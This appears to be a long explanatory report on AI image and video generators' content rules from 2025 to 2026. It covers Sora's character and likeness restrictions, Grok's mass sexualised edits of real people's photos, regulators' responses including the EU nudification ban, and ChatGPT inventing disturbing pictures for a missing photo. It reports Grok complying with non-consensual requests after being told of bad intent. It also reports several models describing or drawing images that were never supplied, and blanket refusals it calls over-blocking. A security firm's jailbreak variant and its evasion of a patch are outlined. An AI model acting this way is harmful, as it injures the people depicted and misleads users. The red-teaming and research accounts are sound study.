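Within days, users had made videos of SpongeBob as a Nazi and of the *Pokémon* character Pikachu committing crimes. The videos resembled the Kirby pictures, but this time the film industry objected. Charles Rivkin, head of the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, said that OpenAI, not the rights holders, was responsible for preventing infringement. Altman had already announced on 3 October that rights holders would get more detailed control over their characters, similar to the opt-in for people.

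This kind of change can make a very large difference, because most people never respond to a request for permission. Suppose that 1,000 companies own characters, that 700 of them would object to their use and 300 wouldn't, and that only a fifth of each group ever replies. (The numbers are invented.)

| Default | Characters available | Available against the owner's wishes | Blocked although the owner wouldn't mind |
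|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 860 | 560 | 0 |
| Opt-in | 60 | 0 | 240 |

Under an opt-out policy, OpenAI would be using most of the objecting companies' characters. Requiring companies to opt in would prevent all such use, but would also block many harmless videos. The same reasoning applies to ChatGPT's opt-out for public figures, which treated anyone who had not opted out as having consented.

The switch removed many offensive cartoons, but only because it removed the characters altogether. Without the owner's permission, a SpongeBob wishing someone a happy birthday was as unacceptable as a Nazi SpongeBob. Users soon complained that the app was refusing harmless videos because they resembled other companies' material.

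OpenAI made a similar retreat over Martin Luther King Jr. after users made disrespectful videos of him, including racist versions of his "I Have a Dream" speech. His daughter Bernice King publicly asked people to stop. On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would no longer depict him while the company strengthened its safeguards. They acknowledged a strong free speech interest in depicting historical figures, but said families should have the final say. Representatives of other dead public figures could also ask OpenAI to stop depicting them.

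OpenAI didn't need a new rule to deal with the racist videos. It already prohibited content that demeans people because of their race, but had failed to enforce this. The halt also covered respectful videos, such as a scene for a history lesson, so it was exactly the kind of blanket refusal that Jang had argued against. OpenAI still had a good reason for it, because a realistic video can pass for real footage and King couldn't correct it. As a general rule, though, the arrangement favours historical figures with active estates over those such as Marx, who has nobody to ask on his behalf.

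Opt-in for living people didn't always work either. The actor Bryan Cranston appeared in Sora videos without his consent, and on 20 October OpenAI promised stronger safeguards in a joint statement with him and the actors' union.

Disney later agreed to license its characters to Sora for three years and planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal collapsed in March 2026, when OpenAI announced that it was discontinuing Sora, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Sora had used a lot of computing power relative to its revenue, so this seems to have been a business decision and isn't good evidence that the content rules had failed.

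### Gore and erotica in late 2026

OpenAI's rule on gore and erotica changed less than one might expect from the talk of creative freedom. Under the Model Spec of October 2025, the assistant shouldn't produce erotica, "extreme gore" or scenes of sexual acts that are against the law or lack consent, unless the context is one "where sensitive content is appropriate", such as science, history, news or art. The rule explicitly covers pictures.

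The BBC quoted the same wording as current in June 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a further update on 18 August, mainly about teenagers and how the assistant handles false premises, but don't mention a change to this rule, so the rule probably still applied in late 2026.

The test has changed since the 2024 rule, from whether content suits a workplace to whether it suits its context. That makes sense, because gore is normal in some workplaces, such as a surgeon's. But nearly every request for a picture could be called artistic, so much depends on the word "appropriate", which OpenAI doesn't define. The two worked examples under the rule are a steamy story set on a train and a biology question. Neither involves a picture, so it's unclear how much blood a horror poster can show before it counts as extreme.

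OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. The ban on hateful content is at the highest level, called root, which nobody can override in any conversation. The rule on erotica and gore is, unusually, one level lower, where OpenAI can override it but users and developers can't. This would let the company offer erotica to some adults without rewriting the rule for everyone.

OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target and "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly". It covers only the model's behaviour, and separate filters can still refuse a picture that the Model Spec allows.

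By September 2026, eighteen months after naming satire as a benefit, OpenAI had apparently become more cautious about it too. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 lists religious satire, religious figures and "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" among the things its safeguards should protect against. The list is in a footnote to a table of test results, and OpenAI may mean only harmful examples. Read literally, though, the list would include the picture of Marx at the mall.

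### The postponed adult mode

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults whose age it could verify. OpenAI first planned to release this "adult mode" in December, then moved it to the first quarter of 2026. When it postponed the release again, a spokesperson said that other work was more urgent but that the company still believed in "treating adults like adults", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. In March 2026 OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely.

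The Next Web, drawing on the Financial Times, gives several reasons. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual material. When engineers used data that included it, the models also produced illegal scenarios, which were hard to filter out. The system for estimating age was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate applied to minors, the system would treat 100,000 of every million as adults. Advisers feared that people would form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot, and some investors didn't think the small potential profit was worth the damage to OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI said it wanted to study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats before deciding.

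According to Parameter's *OpenAI scraps adult chatbot feature and Sora video app in major pivot*, the adult mode would have covered only text; explicit images, audio and video would have remained off limits.

In the forum thread *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a user complained that ChatGPT was still refusing to produce explicit content after Altman's announcement. But Altman had announced a future change, and the written rule still prohibited such content, so this wasn't over-blocking. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the adult mode still had no launch date.

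## Grok, 2024 to 2026: a permissive policy and its reversal under pressure

While OpenAI spent months postponing a text-only adult mode, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was already selling a setting that made sexual videos. xAI had sold the setting since August 2025 as part of its chatbot, Grok, which people can use through Musk's social network X (formerly Twitter) or Grok's own app and website.

### Few restrictions as a selling point

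Grok began generating images for paying X users in August 2024. It used Flux, a model from Black Forest Labs, a start-up that had launched two weeks earlier. Axios' *Musk's Grok bot generates AI images with few limits* (2024) reports that the start-up seemed to have left out most of the guardrails its competitors used, and suggests that this may have been what attracted Musk.

Users made pictures with Grok of Donald Trump as Rambo and Mickey Mouse driving a Tesla. Fortune (2024) described the "hands-off approach" as central to the product's appeal, and quoted a fan who called the new Grok the most "uncensored model" of its class. Musk reposted users' pictures and advertised the subscription at "Only $8/month", according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024).

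The same tool drew Trump flying a plane into the World Trade Center and several famous women in lingerie, according to The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content*. NPR used it to make fake security-camera pictures of people stuffing ballot boxes, which matched a false story about the 2020 election. The ballot pictures are probably more likely to fool people than a picture of Mickey Mouse driving a Tesla.

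It's hard to say whether any of this broke xAI's rules, because xAI had published so few. GZERO Media's *What the Grok is going on?* notes that Grok reportedly banned nudity but that its exact content policies weren't public. TechPlugged's *Musk’s New Grok Upgrade Lets X Users Generate Unrestricted AI Images* reports that The Verge's testers found Grok inconsistent in applying the limits it claimed to have. OpenAI's later argument for looser rules would justify the Rambo and Mickey images quite well, but it wouldn't justify the lingerie images.

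### The "spicy" setting

In August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, which generates a picture from a prompt and can then turn it into a short video. Users choose a "custom", "normal", "fun" or "spicy" preset for the video. Musk called the tool "optimized for maximum fun", according to *From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025).

In The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025), a journalist asked Grok for pictures of "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys", then used the "spicy" setting to turn one into a video. The video showed Swift taking off most of her clothes, leaving her topless. The Independent points out that the prompt hadn't asked for nudity.

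Someone who chooses "spicy" expects something suggestive, so the request was less innocent than "car accident", but xAI decided what the word meant. Microsoft's generator probably put women in underwear beside wrecked cars because of associations it had learned by accident. xAI, by contrast, had deliberately offered a preset that added sexual content, and evidently hadn't stopped it from working on a real person.

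By then xAI's acceptable use policy banned pornographic depictions of people's likenesses, so the video was a failure of enforcement. An obvious fix would have been to turn the preset off whenever a picture showed a recognisable person.

xAI had taken one precaution, which was not to offer "spicy" for photographs that users uploaded. The Consumer Federation of America and 14 other groups acknowledged this when they asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, according to EPIC's *Consumer safety groups are demanding an FTC investigation into Grok’s ‘Spicy’ mode* (2025). They warned that extending the setting to real photographs would be even worse. Four months later, X users were undressing real photographs with a different Grok feature.

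### Undressing people in public replies

Grok has a public account on X, and anyone can address it in a reply to someone else's post. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering photographs, according to The Independent. A user could then reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini. Grok would post the altered picture in the same conversation, where she and her followers could see it.

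Some users had made such requests earlier in December, but the number jumped after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report for the New York Times that Grok posted more than 4.4 million pictures in nine days, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before.

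Most of the people in the pictures weren't famous, and some were children. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) identified public figures in only 6% of a sample.

Users got these pictures by typing plain requests. With most image generators, users see a picture before deciding whether to share it. Grok published pictures immediately, so an output filter was the last chance to block them, and millions got through.

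### What each count measured

Four organisations published figures in early 2026 that measured different things, though people often quote them interchangeably. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, produced the largest estimate.

| Organisation | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 pictures from 25 December to 1 January | Pictures of people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
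| New York Times | 525,000 pictures from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised pictures of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| CCDH | A random 20,000 of the 4.6 million pictures from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised pictures of anyone, including people in underwear or swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Reuters | 55 requests by its own reporters, then 43 more | Requests for a sexualised picture that Grok carried out | 45 (82%), then 29 (67%) |

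AI Forensics based its 53% figure on what people in the pictures were wearing. Bouchaud had one of Google's Gemini models label each picture and checked 100 by hand. The count would have included a woman in an ordinary bikini on a beach, but Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) reports the same figure as "explicit imagery".

The AI Forensics figure for children is just as easy to misread, because the 2% of pictures that showed people who looked 18 or younger included pictures of fully dressed people. Bouchaud checked that group by hand and found 30 pictures of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the whole sample.

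CCDH's definition was broader. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, it covered photorealistic pictures of people in sexual poses or situations, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would probably qualify. The New York Times counted only women, which explains at least part of the gap between its figure of 1.8 million and CCDH's 3 million.

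CCDH found 101 sexualised pictures of children in its sample and scaled this up to an estimate of about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH used the same broad definition here, so the figure includes pictures of children in swimwear.

None of these three counts measured consent. CCDH didn't look at the prompts, so it couldn't distinguish altered photographs of real people from pictures of fictional people or pictures that users requested of themselves. The counts therefore don't show that Grok made 3 million non-consensual pictures, though the true number was surely very large. If only one in ten of the New York Times' 1.8 million pictures showed a real woman who hadn't agreed to it, that would be 180,000 in nine days.

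Earlier estimates differed even more. One analysis cited in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* found up to 6,700 sexualised pictures an hour. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated material, estimated about one a minute, or 60 an hour, according to Indicator. But Copyleaks tried to count only non-consensual pictures in the stream it observed, and called its estimate conservative.

*Grok still produces sexualized images*, a Reuters report carried by the Irish Examiner, describes a test in which nine reporters in the US and UK gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and each other. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions and told Grok that the person hadn't agreed. They ran the test between 14 and 16 January and again on 27 and 28 January. Grok complied with 45 requests in the first round. In 31 of those, the reporters had also warned it that the person was vulnerable,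 and in 17 they had said the picture would be used to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

Reuters didn't ask for full nudity, and Grok didn't produce any. The Reuters percentages measure how often Grok fulfilled requests it was meant to refuse, so they can't be compared with the 53% or the 65%. The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence that Grok improved, because a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed.

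### Each restriction and what it left open

X introduced its first restriction on 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, allowing only paying users to get pictures from Grok's account. Conger and colleagues say this greatly reduced the number of pictures, but subscribers could still use Grok to undress strangers in pictures. AI Forensics found in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) that verified users had made 22% of the pictures before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, and accused X of turning the restriction into a source of income. The complaint is fair, although subscribers are also easier to identify than free users.

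On 13 and 14 January, under 10% of Grok's pictures on X showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. X had not yet announced its next restriction, so it may have changed the filters without saying so or started enforcing that restriction early.

On 14 January X said that nobody, including subscribers, could use Grok's account to put real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis". The block applied worldwide and addressed the main problem, but it left a gap in what counted as revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

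At about the same time, X announced that it would also stop users from generating pictures of real people in revealing clothing in countries "where such content is illegal". It didn't name the countries, so people couldn't tell whether the block protected them.

The most serious gap was in Grok's own app and website, where the restrictions on its X account didn't apply. Reuters got its pictures from the chatbot after X had announced the new rules, when Grok's public X account had mostly stopped making them. Users of the app and website could also make much more explicit material in private than had appeared on X.

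In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that explicit pictures were still available on Grok. So xAI hadn't removed them all, but some could have been made before the restrictions.

### The company's defence

X's main defence was that users were responsible. It said anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", according to TechSpot. It also claimed "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. When Reuters sent xAI detailed questions about its tests, xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

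*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account admitting "lapses in safeguards". Some coverage treated the post as a company statement, but a chatbot can write a plausible apology on request, just as Gemini could write a plausible reason for refusing to draw white couples.

xAI had more control over these pictures than a platform has over uploads, because Grok made them and xAI could have refused the requests. A platform can only take down an uploaded picture, since it already exists. AI Forensics argues that xAI also can't call the misuse unforeseeable, because people got the pictures with simple requests. The users who asked for them still bear much of the blame, and James Broomhall, a lawyer, told Reuters that they could face prosecution in Britain.

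The defence also covered only illegal content. In many countries a fake picture of a stranger in a bikini is probably legal, however humiliating it is for her.

A more sympathetic explanation is that xAI was trying to avoid over-blocking, but this can't account for what Reuters found, because the reporters had told Grok that their intentions were bad. *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”* criticises Grok for giving users the benefit of the doubt. Doing so can be reasonable when an adult makes an ambiguous request about their own photograph, but it is much worse when children may be involved.

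### Investigations and bans

Governments reacted within days. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok around 12 January. California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January, the day X announced its block on bikinis. X had good reason to act quickly, but nobody outside the company can say which threat mattered most.

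Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened its investigation into X on 12 January. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

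By October the investigation had reached the stage where Ofcom decides whether X broke the law, but Ofcom hadn't yet decided, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom had found that some users could see pornography on X without verifying their age. X fixed this, and Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and how X handles complaints.

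The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and announced its own investigation on 26 January. The EU's law on large platforms, the Digital Services Act, covered Grok on X but not Grok's own app and website, so pressure under that law could move the problem from X to the app and website.

### The EU ban on "nudification" systems

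In July 2026 the EU added a ban to its AI Act, and it has applied since 2 December. According to the text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it covers AI systems that produce either of two kinds of material:

- realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent
- child sexual abuse material, as an earlier EU directive defines it

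A company may not offer a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also may not offer a general system, such as a chatbot, if the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without significant technical changes. One bad picture therefore doesn't prove a violation, which makes sense for systems whose output depends partly on chance. The regulation's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, checking prompts and controlling outputs.

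The ban on using a system applies only to people who set out to make the material, so it doesn't cover pictures made by accident. The AI Act's rules for users also generally exclude people acting privately. Someone at home who uses AI to undress a neighbour in a photograph would mainly have to worry about criminal law.

"Intimate parts" means genitals, the pubic area, the anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The table applies the ban to some examples of adults who haven't consented.

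| Material | Does it fall within the ban? |
|---|---|
| A realistic nude made from a colleague's photograph | Yes |
| The same colleague in an ordinary bikini | No, because no intimate parts are visible |
| The topless video of Taylor Swift | Yes, if a system made it today |
| A nude cartoon of a politician | No, because it isn't realistic |

The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) mentions Grok as background to the ban. But the ban would not cover many of the pictures that caused the outcry in January, because they showed people in bikinis or underwear. X's own rule on bikinis is stricter than the law. The ban is more relevant to Grok's app and website, where users made fully nude pictures.

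AI Forensics had argued in January for a broader approach, pointing out that a fake bikini picture, or one that removes a Muslim woman's hijab, can also harm the person in it. But a ban on every picture that shows more skin than the original would also cover apps that let people try on swimwear. The EU's narrower definition is easier to enforce, and leaves the bikini pictures to other laws and the companies' own policies.

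The Commission can enforce the ban against AI systems built into very large platforms, including Grok on X. Its AI Office also supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so it should be responsible for Grok's app and website too. This closes much of the gap left by the Digital Services Act.

National authorities will have to deal with most of the small websites that exist only to undress people in photos. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes one kind of site that requires only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and where the first few pictures are free. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban.

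Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A nudification site with a turnover of €1 million would therefore pay at most €70,000, so forcing it off the market would probably do more good than fining it.

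## ChatGPT, June 2026: disturbing pictures from a photo that was never attached

In June 2026, ChatGPT users got disturbing pictures by asking the chatbot to restore an attached photo without attaching one. ChatGPT often invented an eerie scene and presented it as the restored photo instead of pointing out that the photo was missing. The request barely described a picture, whereas people who used Grok to undress strangers had asked for the pictures they got.

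Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* credits the discovery to Kris Kashtanova, who posted the request on X. Many people replied with weird or frightening pictures of their own. On 8 June Android Authority tried the request on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, first with nothing attached and then with a blank white picture.

| Chatbot | Nothing attached | Blank white picture attached |
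|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Replied that there was no attachment | Invented strange scenes, some of them disgusting |
| Gemini | Invented scenes, mostly harmless, but one too extreme to publish | Returned the same white picture |

Each chatbot handled one situation correctly and failed the other, so noticing a missing file and noticing an empty one seem to be separate abilities. ChatGPT's correct reply also differs from what users on X were getting, perhaps by chance or because OpenAI had already changed something.

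When the tester complained, ChatGPT called its picture "a hallucinated scene" and agreed that it should have said there was nothing to restore. This is a sensible description of the error but, like Grok's apology, it gives little information about the cause.

Gemini had been doing something similar for at least a month. On 1 May the blogger Ludditus, in *Gemini’s Nano Banana 2 can hallucinate images it was never given*, described asking it to redraw an attached picture so that the fat cat was afraid of the mouse. Nothing was attached, but Gemini drew a frightened calico cat with a tiny mouse. Reddit users had posted dozens of other examples, many of which came from asking it to redraw an attached picture as a clumsy scribble.

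In one of those conversations, ChatGPT refused to draw the scribble, saying it might violate its content policies. It then claimed to see a grey tabby on a purple blanket with stars, although no photo was attached, and then refused again. If a filter really objected to a bad drawing of a cat, this was over-blocking.

### The security firm's report and OpenAI's response

Mindgard, a British red-teaming company, slightly altered the viral request, and ChatGPT produced pictures of graphic violence, some of them sexualised.

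The company shared its findings with OpenAI in May but got only an automated reply, according to the BBC report that Capital FM republished. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the request, and say the block was easy to get around. After the BBC contacted OpenAI in June, OpenAI said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The BBC also understood that OpenAI was adding protections to make the model less likely to draw anything in response.

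Mindgard said the request still worked after a few more small changes. Graphic Online, which also carried the BBC report, captioned one redacted picture as made after OpenAI said it had dealt with the prompt. So the fix was incomplete in June, at least against people trying to defeat it. It may have worked much better against those who only copied the joke from X. OpenAI has released two newer image models since then, and Mindgard's June results can't show how those respond.

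In July Mindgard reported that the technique also worked on Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) adds that Grok repeatedly refused when Axios staff tried it, and that Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Both accounts can be true, because a technique that works only occasionally can easily fail in a few attempts.

### Answering questions about a picture that isn't there

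Chatbots that can read pictures often fail to notice when a picture is missing. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) took questions about pictures in 20 subject areas, removed the pictures, and put the questions to leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time. With the kind of extra instructions testers commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The descriptions included made-up details such as car number plates and expiry dates.

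The invented pictures also skewed toward disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a patient from a missing chest X-ray, brain scan, heart trace, tissue slide or skin photo, 200 times for each type. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases together far outnumbered it. Heart attacks came up often, and so did melanoma, even though most moles are harmless.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation. Their argument has three parts:

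1. In training, every question comes with the picture it is about. A model that answers without a picture never meets a case where that is a mistake, so nothing in training discourages it.
2. When the picture is missing, the model behaves roughly as if it had received the likeliest picture for that question.
3. People keep pictures, and ask questions about them, because there is something to see. The likeliest picture is therefore a noteworthy one, such as a mole that worried somebody.

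The second part is an assumption about what the model does internally, but the first has experimental support. The researchers trained ten models further on questions with blank or wrong pictures, where the correct response was to decline. The models accepted the blank or wrong picture as evidence in 45% to 88% of tests before this training, and in 3% to 18% afterwards. But one of the models, trained four times with different random starting points, then also declined between 3.5% and 25% of questions that had a good picture. Training a chatbot to notice missing photos may therefore also make it sometimes overlook real ones.

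These studies tested models that describe pictures, whereas ChatGPT drew one. Still, the chatbot has to interpret a request before the image generator draws. If the chatbot wrongly treats the photo as attached, the generator receives an instruction to restore a photo but no information about what the photo shows.

Generators, unlike chatbots, usually can't reply that a request makes no sense. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) studied what the generator Midjourney does with words it doesn't recognise. It still draws something, and often draws much the same picture for different words. For example, the Tagalog word "pagpag", which refers to a dish made from scavenged leftovers, could produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. The researchers identified ten such "default images" by hand, then found more in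 an analysis of over 750,000 pictures.

A woman with a cloud for a face is odd but not gruesome. An uninformative request can evidently produce a bland, decorative picture, so the lack of information alone doesn't explain why the "restored" photos were so unpleasant.

### Guidance with a strong prompt and a nearly empty one

Generators that use guidance treat a nearly empty request very differently from a clear one. The version of guidance that most diffusion models use comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the developer hides the caption from a random share of the examples, so one model learns to predict the noise both with a caption and without. When the model later generates a picture, the system makes both predictions at each step and combines them:

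result = u + w(c − u)

Here u is the prediction without the prompt, c is the prediction with it, and w is the strength of the guidance. The difference c − u is what the prompt contributes. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (Golan, Nitzan and colleagues, 2025) uses this form of the formula. In Ho and Salimans's version, a strength of 0 corresponds to w = 1 here.

At w = 0 the system ignores the prompt, and at w = 1 it uses c. Above 1 it goes past c and further from u, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains. Raising w makes pictures match their prompts more closely, but also makes them more typical and less varied.

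Each prediction is a long list of numbers, and the formula applies to each number separately. The table shows this for one number, with w = 5 and invented values.

| Prompt | u | c | c − u | Result | Part of the result due to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A red fire engine outside a fire station | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| A nearly empty request | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

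With the fire engine, the prompt accounts for about 95% of the result. With the nearly empty request, half of the result is what the model would have drawn with no prompt, which could be almost anything from its training pictures. The other half comes from a difference of 0.02, which the guidance multiplies by five. That difference might come from one slightly suggestive word, or from a mood the request shares with certain captions.

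The effect on whole scenes can be large, as a rough calculation with the idealised formula used earlier for Microsoft's abortion slogans shows. Suppose that grim scenes make up 2% of all pictures, and that the wording of a request raises this to 3%. With w = 5, grim scenes get a weight of 0.03⁵ ÷ 0.02⁴, or about 0.15, and everything else gets 0.97⁵ ÷ 0.98⁴, or about 0.93. Grim scenes then make up 14% of the output. If the wording had no effect on them, they would stay at 2%. A user who typed "a birthday card with balloons" would hardly ever see a grim scene, because that prompt makes them much less likely than they are in general.

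It's unclear whether this happened in ChatGPT, because OpenAI has disclosed little about its model's design and hasn't said whether it uses guidance. OpenAI described the 2025 model as autoregressive, and *VTBench* (2025) inferred the same from the way it rewrote unreadable text into sensible words. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) found evidence that a diffusion model turns the result into the final pixels, which would make the system a hybrid. When OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026, its research lead Boyuan Chen called the architecture completely new but wouldn't say which approach it used, according to Neurohive's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*. Developers have applied guidance to both autoregressive and diffusion models, so knowing which type ChatGPT uses wouldn't show whether it uses guidance. A model without guidance would still fill an empty request from its learned associations, but it wouldn't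 exaggerate small hints in this way.

### Negative prompts and Loab

A negative prompt uses the same formula. The system replaces u with n, the prediction for the text that the picture should avoid:

result = n + w(c − n)

Suppose someone asks for a portrait and enters "smile" as the negative prompt. On a scale where 0 is a neutral mouth, 1 is a broad smile and negative numbers are frowns, an ordinary portrait has a slight smile, so c = 0.2, and the prediction for "smile" is n = 0.9. With w = 5, the result is 0.9 + 5 × (0.2 − 0.9) = −2.6. The user wanted 0, a face that isn't smiling, but got a frown well beyond the ordinary range. The formula can't represent "not smiling" and only moves the result some distance away from smiling.

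Negative prompts can also add the object they are meant to remove. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, tested them on Stable Diffusion 2 and found that they take effect later than ordinary prompts, because there is nothing to remove until the main subject has begun to appear. When they applied the negative prompt "glasses" only in the first three of 30 steps, the finished portrait had glasses, although the same portrait without any negative prompt didn't. Their explanation is that subtracting a shape from a plain background leaves an outline, which later steps fill in.

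Negative prompts are quite useful when used carefully. Golan and colleagues wanted pictures of "a new type of pet" but kept getting cats, so they had a second model check the unfinished picture and add "cat" to the negative prompt whenever it detected one. This produced animals that nobody would recognise, as the researchers intended.

Overshooting may explain "Loab", a character that became briefly famous in September 2022. The artist Steph Maj Swanson reported asking an image generator for the opposite of Marlon Brando and getting a skyline logo with meaningless lettering. Swanson then asked for the opposite of the logo, presumably expecting Brando, but got several pictures of the same distressed older woman with red patches on her cheeks. Swanson named her after lettering in one of the pictures. When Swanson combined the woman's picture with others, the woman kept reappearing, and some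 of the results were very gory.

If the software treated the request as a negative prompt with no ordinary prompt beside it, then c is the unprompted prediction u, and the formula becomes n + w(u − n). On a scale of flat, clean lettering from 0 to 1, a logo might score 0.9 and an average picture 0.1. With w = 5, the result is −3.1, which is lower than any picture can score. Because a logo has no real opposite, the system pushes towards whatever the model has learned to treat as least like one, perhaps a close, heavily textured photograph of a human face. It pushes in the same direction every time, which would explain why the same woman turned up in several pictures.

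That explains a recurring face better than it explains the gore. Swanson speculated that the model stored the woman close to violent pictures, so mixing her with other material tended to bring some of them in. This is possible, but nobody could check it because Swanson declined to name the software. Swanson also chose which pictures to publish. If one mixture in 20 came out gory, 200 mixtures would yield ten gory pictures, enough for a frightening thread. Starting each new mixture from the nastiest result would make the series get steadily worse even if the woman had no special connection with violence. Some people suspected that the whole thing was a horror story written for the internet. Others objected to treating a woman with an apparent skin condition as a monster.

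### Why the "restored" photos were unpleasant

The missing-photo request contained no negative prompt that users could see, so its pictures are at best loosely related to Loab. Several other proposed explanations account for different parts of the problem.

Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the violent pictures, blames the training data. He wrote that such an artificial picture still "has ties to real images, and the real world". Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, suggested that Grok's pictures looked more stylised than ChatGPT's because the two models were trained on different material.

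The model learns what things look like only from its training pictures, so they must matter in some way. But the experiment in *No Safe Dose* showed that a violent picture doesn't prove the training data contained similar ones. The training data also can't explain why this request went wrong, because ChatGPT's generator had the same training when it handled other requests, such as birthday cards, without trouble.

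The wording of the request explains that difference better. In a discussion of Mindgard's findings on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, several people argued that even the original joke made the missing photo sound unusual. Others replied that a friend who described a photo that way might be sending a badly cooked dinner or an embarrassing holiday snap. Both sides have a point, because the hint was weak but the nearly empty request gave the model nothing else to use. In the example above, a weak hint raised the share of grim scenes from 2% to 14%.

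The May pictures support this explanation. They also followed a missing attachment, but the requests mentioned cats or scribbles, and at least some of the results were cats. The word "restore" may also have influenced the pictures, because the photos that people want restored are mostly old, faded and damaged, and often show people who have died. A generator that has learned this association would tend to produce something ghostly even without a learned tendency towards gore. This last idea is a guess, but someone could easily test it by sending a few hundred requests with the word "restore" and a few hundred with "brighten", all without attachments, and comparing the results.

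Android Authority suspected that a different part of the wording was responsible. The request told the chatbot to create an image and not to ask questions, which ruled out the most useful response, "You forgot to attach the photo." The results in *Mirage* make this plausible, because models invented missing pictures more often when given extra instructions about how to answer. But pressure to answer explains only why users got a picture at all, not why the picture was disturbing.

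The viral request had no violent or sexual words to trigger a prompt filter. Most of the eerie pictures probably didn't trigger an output filter either, because a picture of a sad stranger in a dim corridor breaks no rule. But the output filter should have stopped the graphic pictures, since OpenAI's written rule bars extreme gore outside contexts such as news and art, and nobody had supplied such a context. OpenAI did have an output filter, contrary to what several Hacker News users concluded, but it missed some forbidden pictures even in OpenAI's own tests.

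The most likely explanation combines most of these: the instruction not to ask questions led ChatGPT to produce a picture, slight hints in the wording made the picture grim, and an imperfect output filter let the worst ones through. The training data probably influenced how realistic the pictures looked. The claim about wording is the most likely to be wrong, because it rests on a handful of examples that people chose to post.

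### Whether the output was "spontaneous"

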